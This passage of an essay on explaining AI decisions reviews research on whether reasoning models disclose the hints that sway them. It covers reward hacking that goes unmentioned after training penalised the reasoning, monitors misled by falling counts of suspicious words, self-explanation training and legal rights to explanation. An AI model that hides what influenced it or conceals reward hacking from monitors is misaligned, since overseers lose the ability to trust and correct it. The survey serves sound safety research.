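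In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Further training that rewarded correct answers made mentions of the hint slightly more frequent at first, but the improvement then stopped. In another experiment, models were trained to exploit hints for a higher score, and their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

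Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 per cent of those with hints. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

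Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9 per cent of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5 per cent of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps models are more likely to mention a hint that conflicts with their own reasoning than one that agrees with it.

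These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. A difference of ten percentage points between two studies may therefore come entirely from the scoring.

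The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was much larger. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. This evidence does not establish Young's conclusion that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A keyword search detects mentions of the hint, not statements that it mattered, and answers may omit the hint simply because they are short. But a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, whatever the reason for the omission.

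Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, set a stricter standard. They counted only reasoning that stated a decision to adapt the answer to the user, because a model can mention in passing that a user is conservative and write a conservative answer without ever stating that it is adapting the answer. In one scenario, a county board was about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received information about the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The information arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool the model had apparently used.

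If F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and V is the share of those for which the reasoning states the decision, then the share that follow it silently is

F × (1 − V)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions this in 40 per cent of those cases, then 30 per cent of all answers follow the preference without mentioning it.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The drop from user's message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed how often they stated the decision by no more than 7 points. The tool result is worrying for AI agents, which get much of their information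 through tools.

However, each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the preference by coincidence. Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers matched, depending on the condition, which is close to what we would expect if the models had ignored the preference and picked a side. Gema and colleagues tried to limit this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. Even so, the cue may not have affected some of the matching answers that didn't mention it, and in those cases the model would have had no influence to disclose.

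### When training penalises the reasoning

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut to a high score, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The model's reasoning may describe the shortcut openly, and penalising such passages may seem sensible.

In a small Google training run that did not contribute to any product, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2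 to 36.4 per cent.

If the signs of hacking roughly track the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459, but someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have reported a great improvement.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

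*Predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent, with damage to the reasoning in only some cases. Accidents of this kind have also happened elsewhere, and *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that they can mislead developers about how well a model behaves. A later model that learns from the reasoning of an affected one could also inherit some of its omissions. The same critique adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on written reasoning.

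### Reasoning that leaves no text

A model can also omit a step because it didn't need to write it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, studied two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

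The first ability improves as models get better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ) )

where N is the number of tokens and P(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity before further training reason better without writing, and that some changes in network design have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects other evidence for the connection with perplexity and wants every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

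A model's control over its reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of such control as reassuring. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a great deal of control, and that nobody noticed at first because the test did not exist when Google released the model.

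OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, and neither shows that any particular piece of reasoning is false. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still write out the steps it really used. But the less a model needs the text, the less reason there is to assume that the text contains everything that mattered. The trend is also awkward because lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals.

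### Right answers with wrong reasons

Explanations written after an answer have their own problems. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked six language models to say whether texts were written by a person or a language model, and then to explain each answer. Three people judged whether each explanation was correct, and they agreed closely with one another. These are the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six models on average:

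| Source of the text | GPT-4o's answer | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | right (78) | 41 | 37 |
| Person | wrong (22) | 2 | 20 |
| Language model | right (64) | 51 | 13 |
| Language model | wrong (36) | 8 | 28 |

GPT-4o gave a bad explanation for 50 of its 142 right answers, or 35 per cent. It also gave a good explanation for 10 of its 58 wrong answers. The most common fault across the models was citing vague or irrelevant features of the text. Other faults were inventing features that the text did not have and drawing the wrong conclusion from real ones.

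The judges could not tell which features GPT-4o had used, so they were marking its explanations as arguments for the answer. Some of the 50 bad arguments could still correctly name the features it used, for instance if GPT-4o did call a text machine-written because it was formal. To find out, the researchers would have had to make such texts less formal and ask GPT-4o again.

### Training models to describe their own computations

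A more direct approach is to measure what a model does and then train it to report the result. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this with three tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In each task, they trained an *explainer* model to report facts about a fixed *target* model. The explainer was either a copy of the target or a different model.

1. **Describing features.** The explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and has to describe the text that activates it. The correct answers were existing labels for features that sparse autoencoders had found.
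2. **Predicting the effect of a patch.** The target reads "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes, and to what.
3. **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without it.

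The last task trains explainers on the hint experiment. The researchers ran the target with and without the hint, so they knew the correct prediction each time. The table shows how often explainers got every part of the prediction right on the second and third tasks.

| Task and target | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
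| Patch, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Hint, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Hint, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

In each row, "other model" means the other model in the pair. Without training, the models were very poor at this. Untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had designed the questions so that this often happened. Training greatly improved the predictions, and each model learned to explain itself better than the other model could explain it. This was true even of Llama, the weaker explainer overall.

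Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals in a way that other models can't. The advantage on the hint task may have a simpler cause. A copy of Qwen could ignore the hint, work out the question itself, and report that answer. It would often be right because it has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes as the target. The report would still be a true feature explanation, since it correctly states what would happen without the hint, but the model would not have needed to observe its own internals.

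One of the researchers' own checks supports this doubt. They trained a version of the patch explainer without giving it the replacement activation. Qwen's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent, which is still higher than Llama's score with the activation. Most of Qwen's success, and its lead over Llama, must therefore have come from something other than that activation.

The first task used Llama-3.1-8B as the target, and another language model scored each description from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the label.

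| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 |

The target did better than Qwen and slightly better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But its close relatives did just as well, so the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. Having similar activations seems to matter instead. Llama-3-8B's activations are very close to the target's, while Qwen's are almost unrelated to them. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its chat version beat it 57 to 43.

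These scores also depend on the labels, which an automatic system produced. A person examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest possible score and sorted them by what had gone wrong.

| Source of the problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Vague or wrong label | 43.5% |
| Mistake by the explainer | 27% |
| Feature so rarely active that it is hard to describe | 18% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |

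One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label said that it responded to technical computing terms, but the trained explainer correctly described it as responding to phrases that express a contrast. In another test, a program used each description to predict when the feature would be active. The explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels it was trained on (45.1 against 43.3).

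Li and colleagues conclude that automatic scores may underestimate the explainer. That is fair for the lowest-scoring descriptions, but nobody made the same check on the highest-scoring ones. If a label is wrong and the explainer has learned to make the same kind of mistake, the judge will mark its answer correct. A score of 76 therefore measures agreement with unreliable labels, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The patch and hint tasks don't have this problem, because their correct answers come from running the target.

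### What is stated confidence worth?

A model can also report on its own errors, most simply by stating how sure it is. Such statements are *calibrated* if they match the model's record, so that answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time:

P(answer is right | stated confidence = c) = c

The confidence a language model states differs from the probabilities a classifier calculates for its labels. A language model writes "90 per cent" the same way it writes any other words, so the figure has to be tested separately.

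A model's confidence can be calibrated without showing where the model errs. Suppose the hospital's language model makes the same decisions as the triage formula and states 86 per cent confidence for each of the 500 patients it sends home. This is perfectly calibrated, because 430 of them can safely go. But the decision is right for 90 per cent of the patients without asthma and only 70 per cent of those with it. If the model stated 90 per cent for patients without asthma and 70 per cent for those with it, it would still be calibrated, and the woman's doctor would have a reason to recheck the decision.

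A common measure, the *Brier score*, hardly registers the difference. It averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always states 86 scores 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.120. The more useful model scores

(400 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.21) / 500 = 0.114

A hospital that compared only these averages might think the two models equally good at warning of mistakes.

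Some evidence suggests that language models can recognise when they are likely to be wrong. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that models can predict, to a significant degree, whether they will answer a question correctly. Ji and colleagues let their models answer "undecided" instead of making them choose between person and machine. Average performance rose by 5.6 per cent and errors in the explanations fell by 13.3 per cent. GPT-4o gained more than the smaller models, some of which barely improved.

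But people decided which texts should count as undecided, choosing those that seemed impossible to classify. A model could do well by recognising texts that are hard for everybody, yet give no warning of its own weaknesses. The larger number of options also changed the scoring, so part of the improvement may not reflect better judgement. Stated confidence is best treated as a rough warning until someone has compared it with the results for that model, task and groups of cases.

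### Rationalisation or partial truth?

One interpretation of these results is that language models rationalise. They learn to explain themselves from text in which people give respectable reasons, and ordinary training doesn't favour a true explanation over one that only sounds right. This would explain why models leave hints unmentioned and why untrained Qwen predicts that a hint made no difference. In Google's experiment, a penalty meant to improve behaviour made the written reasoning less informative, which is an even bigger problem for anyone who relies on that reasoning.

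The other reading is that the accounts are incomplete but useful, and that training can improve them. The best model in Young's study acknowledged nine in ten of the hints that changed its answer. Young also cites Feng and colleagues, who found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, and Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help a monitor catch bad behaviour even if it doesn't exactly match the internal computation. Li and colleagues' results on hints are the clearest example of training improving the accounts.

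In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that has high *mutual information* with the output, meaning that reading it helps someone predict the model's answer. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it gives the model no direct incentive to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had rewarded reasoning that got past a monitor. All three improved. With ordinary models, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

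However, reasoning can predict an answer without explaining it, as the false triage formula showed. Reasoning that consisted only of "I will send her home" would predict the decision perfectly without giving the reason for it. The method should therefore help most when people want a warning of what a model is about to do, and less when they want to know which features it used.

The hint experiments measure recall, here the share of known influences that a model mentions. They don't measure precision, the share of the reasons it gives that really affected the answer. A model could acknowledge every planted hint and still cite a blood oxygen reading that made no difference. Its silence about an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent, but we know much less about how far to believe the reasons it gives. Li and colleagues test for both faults with a hint task that penalizes the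 explainer for missing a hint that mattered and for claiming that one mattered when it didn't. They still advise checking self-descriptions against experiments on the model whenever the stakes are high.

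## Who needs which kind, and what does the law ask for?

Suppose a clerk mistypes a date of birth, so the triage model treats a 70-year-old man without asthma as if he were 40. He scores 0.10 instead of 0.30, and the hospital sends him home. When he complains, the hospital points out that his blood oxygen was normal. That doesn't help him find the mistake, and half of the patients like him need a bed despite a normal reading. If the hospital had told him his score was low because he was not over 65, he would have found the mistake.

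Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, argue that what an explanation must contain depends on what somebody will use it for, which they call its functional role. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor data, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the decision so that it can decide who is responsible for the damage. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that an explanation made for one role is useless to people in the others. That is too strong, since the hospital's developer would also want to know about the mistyped date. But the wrong kind of explanation often does fail its users, in ways that differ from one user to another.

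### Four users of the triage model

A developer repairing the model needs an error explanation first, because the errors have to be found before their causes. A feature explanation alone would draw attention to the asthma term, which causes none of the errors. Justifications would be worse, because they are easiest to find for correct decisions. The model sends 500 patients home. Of the 358 with normal blood oxygen, only 14 (4 per cent) need a bed, so a developer who read only the files of those 358 would think the model very safe. Of the other 142, 56 (39 per cent) need a bed.

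A doctor deciding whether to follow the model's advice needs a justification for it, or evidence against it. Gilpin and colleagues think that a doctor warned of possible heart failure will want the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with other patients, and an account of how the prognosis would change if some factors changed. The last is risky because it describes a change in the model's prediction, which a doctor may mistake for a medical fact. With the triage model, for instance, a doctor could conclude that asthma protects the 40-year-old woman. Her oxygen reading and the model's 30 per cent error rate on young asthmatics are more useful to the doctor.

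McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) add in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that the usual explanation methods can't show why a feature should have the weight it does. If a patient asks, the people who chose the data and trained the model have to answer.

Someone contesting a decision, like the man with the wrong date of birth, needs a feature explanation. An error explanation might lead the hospital to review his case, but it wouldn't tell him which fact to correct. A justification can hide an unlawful reason, as in the study that defended a racist system with true statistics.

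An auditor needs explanations of where the system errs. Gilpin and colleagues say that auditors and regulators need to compare cases, review performance as a whole, and trace the decisions of people as well as algorithms. If the hospital gave an auditor copies of 500 letters, each truthfully explaining that the patient went home because they were not over 65, the auditor would learn the rule but not that 70 of those patients needed a bed.

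Gilpin and colleagues also want the explanations given to patients to build trust and confidence. This fits badly with their own warning about systems that people trust without good reason.

### Refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

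This rule requires only a feature explanation. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must give the real reason, even if that reason seems absurd or its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. A notice that gave a sensible reason the system never used would break the rule.

The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or it can compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the hospital had to explain in the second way why it refused the woman with asthma a bed. It would compare her with the lowest-scoring patients it admits, who are those over 65 with asthma.

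| Factor | Her points | Shortfall from the average patient | Shortfall from the lowest-scoring admitted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Asthma | −0.08 | 0.064 | 0 |

The letter would give her age and her asthma as reasons under the first method, and only her age under the second. Both letters would be accurate, but a hospital that expected complaints from asthmatics would presumably prefer the second.

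### A refused phone contract in Austria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about what this meant. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the regulation. They reported broad agreement that it required automated decisions to be justifiable. They also cited the legal scholar Hildebrandt, who thought it called for justification rather than an account of how the system reached its decision.

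The Court of Justice of the European Union took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached her score, it said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had classed her as unable to pay.

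An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who was scored should receive the data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the result it had given her and the one behind the refusal.

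The words "actually applied" make this a right to a faithful feature explanation. An argument that she was a bad credit risk, however convincing, would not satisfy it if the argument relied on facts the system had not used. The Court said the purpose of the right is to let people give their side and contest the decision. It did not require Dun & Bradstreet to disclose how often its scores were wrong.

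The Court also held that a company that wants to keep information secret as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. So somebody other than the company can check the explanation, even if the person can't.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, the Court had already extended that category in 2023 to credit scores on which another company's decision heavily depends. If a doctor looks at the triage score and then makes up her own mind, the right probably doesn't cover her decision.

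### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such mixed decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Wendehorst and Dorffner think the article covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the result. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, so the invented model could well count as high-risk.

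Suppose a doctor considers the woman's score of 0.02 and her normal oxygen reading, and sends her home. The hospital would have to mention both in its explanation. Blood oxygen is an outside feature for the model, but the doctor used it, so it is a main element of the decision. Article 86 therefore seems to require a feature explanation of the whole procedure, including the doctor's reasoning. If nobody had looked at the reading until she complained, it could still justify the decision but would not belong in the explanation.

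It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act. The main rules for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to the amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date stayed in August 2026. So Article 86 appears to apply already.

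However, the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed. The woman's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, which is already public. The hospital's lawyer could then cite another amended article. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules start only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On that reading, Article 86 gives her no right against a system now in use. The amended text does not settle this, so in December 2026 the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint wherever it applies.

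### Decisions by public bodies

People can't switch tax offices the way they can switch banks, and public bodies often have to justify their decisions as well as describe them. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so its lawyers can't later defend the decision on better grounds. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the same court required a rational connection between the facts an agency had found and the choice it made. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions.

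This duty on public bodies is stricter than the rule for lenders. "The age of your car" may be enough of a reason for a bank to give, but a public body would have to explain why the car's age matters. The duty also excludes many justifications that would satisfy a doctor, such as a favourable oxygen reading taken after the decision.

Courts usually accept an official's stated grounds as the real ones, since they have no good way to find out what the official was thinking. An official who relies on a learned model could state sensible grounds that the model never used, perhaps without realising it. A court could check whether the model used those grounds, because someone can rerun it with different inputs.

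### When the explainer has something to lose

When people have a right to an explanation, the organisation that made the decision usually writes it. Bordt and colleagues think this defeats the purpose. They distinguish *cooperative* contexts, in which everyone wants the same thing, from *adversarial* ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to get helpful explanations, whereas a bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it.

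They argue that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true, but that a complicated model has many defensible explanations and no single true one. The bank can therefore choose the one that is hardest to contest, and an outsider will have trouble showing that it chose badly.

The bank can influence the result in several ways. It can choose the explanation method and its settings, and attribution methods often disagree. It can choose the comparison group, as the hospital did in the two letters about asthma. It can also choose the model with its explanations in mind. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their SHAP values for the same patient could be quite different. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When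 they switched to a different type of model that made the same decision about a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals still worked.

Some of this evidence shows less than it seems to. The two diabetes models may really have worked differently, as the two triage formulas did, and each of the 100 counterfactuals is true of the credit model. But the bank chooses which counterfactuals to give the applicant. If one is "you would have got the loan with a higher income" and another is "you would have got it at a different address", a bank worried about a discrimination claim will send the first.

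The same model can also fall into both contexts. A hospital may want its developer to know everything about the triage model but want the woman's lawyer to know as little as possible.

### Could better rules or outside tests help?

The law could take away some of the choice, for example by naming the method and the comparison group, though the company would still choose the model. Another possibility is to let recipients test the model themselves. If the woman could enter her own details into the triage model and change them one at a time, she would soon discover that asthma lowers the score, whichever letter the hospital had sent her. But with 20 features, she might not know which to change first.

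The Dun & Bradstreet judgment also allows courts and authorities to inspect the system. Inspection protects well against false explanations, but less well against true ones that somebody has carefully selected. Bordt and colleagues point out that even an examiner with the source code and the training data could not tell which of several defensible explanations was correct.

They recommend that an outside examiner ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions. To check whether an explanation matches the system at all, the examiner must be able to run the system on chosen cases, and anyone who can do that can look for discrimination directly. Two of the tests they mention are *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and *equal opportunity*, which requires equal rates among the people who deserve a favourable decision. For the triage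 model and asthma, these are

P(admitted | asthma) = P(admitted | no asthma)

P(admitted | needs care, asthma) = P(admitted | needs care, no asthma)

| Group | Admitted | Admitted, of those who need care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| No asthma | 400 of 800 (50%) | 320 of 360 (89%) |

The model passes the first test perfectly and fails the second. An examiner with only the decisions would find nothing wrong, because the second test needs the ground truth, which is often hard to get. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

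The second test shows that asthmatics who need a bed are more likely to go without one, but it doesn't show why. This happens because asthmatics who need care are younger on average and the model sends younger patients home, not because of the asthma term. Somebody would still need a feature explanation to find this out.

Bordt and colleagues also conclude that if society is unwilling to leave any discretion to the companies that use unreadable models, it will have to ban those models for the purpose and require readable ones. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. The triage formula is very readable, but the hospital could still choose between two accurate letters unless it had to show patients the formula.

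Their case against relying on companies' explanations to expose discrimination is convincing, but less so against explanations that let people correct mistakes about themselves. An examiner could test the triage model on ten thousand patients and publish excellent error rates without coming across the man with the wrong date of birth.

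## Are these really three separate kinds?

People use the three kinds of explanation for different purposes, but that doesn't prove they are separate. A better test is to change one part of the triage example at a time and see which explanations remain true.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose again that everyone over 65 draws a pension and nobody younger does. The hospital replaces the triage model with one that receives the pension entry instead of the patient's age:

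score = 0.10 + 0.20 (if the patient draws a pension) − 0.08 (if the patient has asthma)

The new model gives all thousand patients the same scores as before, so it makes the same 160 wrong decisions. The younger asthmatics are still an error slice, and the woman's normal blood oxygen is as good a reason to send her home as before. But the feature explanation has changed. Entering her as over 65 used to raise her score to 0.22, and now it makes no difference.

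In the next case, the model is the original one, but a new inhaler means that only 10 of the 100 younger asthmatics need hospital care, instead of 30. The woman's score is still low for the same reasons, but the error rate for her group falls to 10 per cent, below the 14.4 per cent for everyone else, so the error slice disappears. If normal oxygen readings are as common as before among patients who need care and among those who don't, a normal reading now puts her chance of needing care at about 3 per cent (2 of 74), compared with 10 per cent before. A low reading puts it at only 31 per cent (8 of 26), so it no longer defeats the decision to send her home.

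Error explanations and justifications both stay the same after one of these changes and both differ after the other, so the two changes don't separate them. Changing the model's decisions but not the patients does. If the hospital raises the weight on asthma to +0.05, the model admits all the younger asthmatics and is wrong about 70 of them instead of 30. A normal reading still means the woman has a 10 per cent chance of needing care, but it is now a reason to reject the model's decision.

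| What changes | Feature explanation | Error explanation | What a normal reading shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses pensions instead of age | changes | stays | stays |
| A new inhaler makes younger asthmatics safer | stays | changes | changes |
| The weight on asthma rises to +0.05 | changes | changes | stays |

A single output can be well justified even when the system used a bad feature and is usually wrong on similar inputs. Suppose a desert farm has nine cows and one camel, and the classifier that tells cows from camels by the background labels a picture of each animal "camel". It has used a bad feature, and nine of its ten labels are wrong. But if the photographer's notebook records that the seventh picture shows the camel, there is an excellent reason to accept the label on that picture.

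You can still derive one kind of explanation from another if you have extra information. If you have the triage formula and know which patients need care, you can work out every error. You can also work out every decision from knowing which patients need care and which decisions were wrong, because there are only two options. But you still couldn't tell from this whether the model had used age or pensions.

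### What if two learners always agree?

The two triage models agree on all thousand patients, but not on every record that someone could type in. The original model gave 0.10 to the man with the wrong date of birth, but the pension model would have given him 0.30.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that an attribution method should give identical results for any two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs. They call this requirement *implementation invariance*. Their reason is that training can settle on either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and this accident should not affect the attributions. Integrated gradients meets the requirement because it uses only the slopes of the function. If they are right, replacing a learner with a perfect equivalent can change only the features computed internally, not which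 inputs were used.

For example, a network that outputs yes when exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true could detect "at least one" and rule out "both". Another could detect "only A" or "only B". The two networks would always give the same answers using different internal features.

Even for a single network, we may not be able to tell which account is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on this task and tested two candidate algorithms against it by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched the network in several different places. This challenges the idea that facts about the learner determine one correct explanation of its internal features. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any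 explanation that supports prediction and control, or requiring explanations to pass several different kinds of test.

Real learners usually differ in some of their outputs as well. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained five types of model, all with low error. By the true formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments, with Shapley values of 25 and 24. Two of the models reversed that order. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) discusses equally accurate models that identify different genes as important. A laboratory's choice of which genes to study next could therefore depend on which model it trained. But *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that different attributions are not conclusive evidence that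 two models work differently.

### Features that stand in for others

Now suppose the hospital calculates Shapley values for the original triage model and includes the pension entry, which the model never receives. The result depends on how the calculation treats features that go together. *Interventional* values come from setting some features by hand and leaving the others as they are in the general population. *Observational* values come from learning some facts about a patient and predicting the score from them. For a set of features S, the two quantities are

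interventional: v(S) = average of f(x) when someone sets the features in S

observational: v(S) = average of f(x) among cases that have those values of S

If we learn that the woman draws no pension, we know she is not over 65, so her expected score falls by 0.100. Learning her age as well doesn't change the score further. The observational method therefore splits the 0.100 between pension and age.

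| Feature | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| Pension | 0 | −0.050 |
| Asthma | −0.064 | −0.064 |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in real records in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They trained a model on data from 25,535 people in a health survey to predict who would die within five years. The model received waist size but not body mass index. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, while the observational method gave it some.

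Only the interventional values explain which features the model used. The observational values also depend on which features are correlated in the world, which can be useful. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, hypothetical loan applicants changed their features to average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Their predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. In another test, 40 of 1,000 genes affected a simulated response to a drug, and the observational ranking identified more of the 40. A claim that a lender discriminates by postcode needs both kinds of fact, that the model uses postcodes and that postcodes are correlated with race.

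The interventional method shares a problem with deletion tests. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the method may have to run the model on cases unlike its training data, such as a 40-year-old who draws an old-age pension.

Stand-ins also expose a weakness in the definition of justification, since a fact can be missing from the learner's inputs and still be worthless as an independent check. "She draws no pension" qualifies as a justification for sending the woman home because it cites an outside feature. But the model sends home only people who draw no pension, so this fact adds nothing to its decision.

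### Human names for internal features

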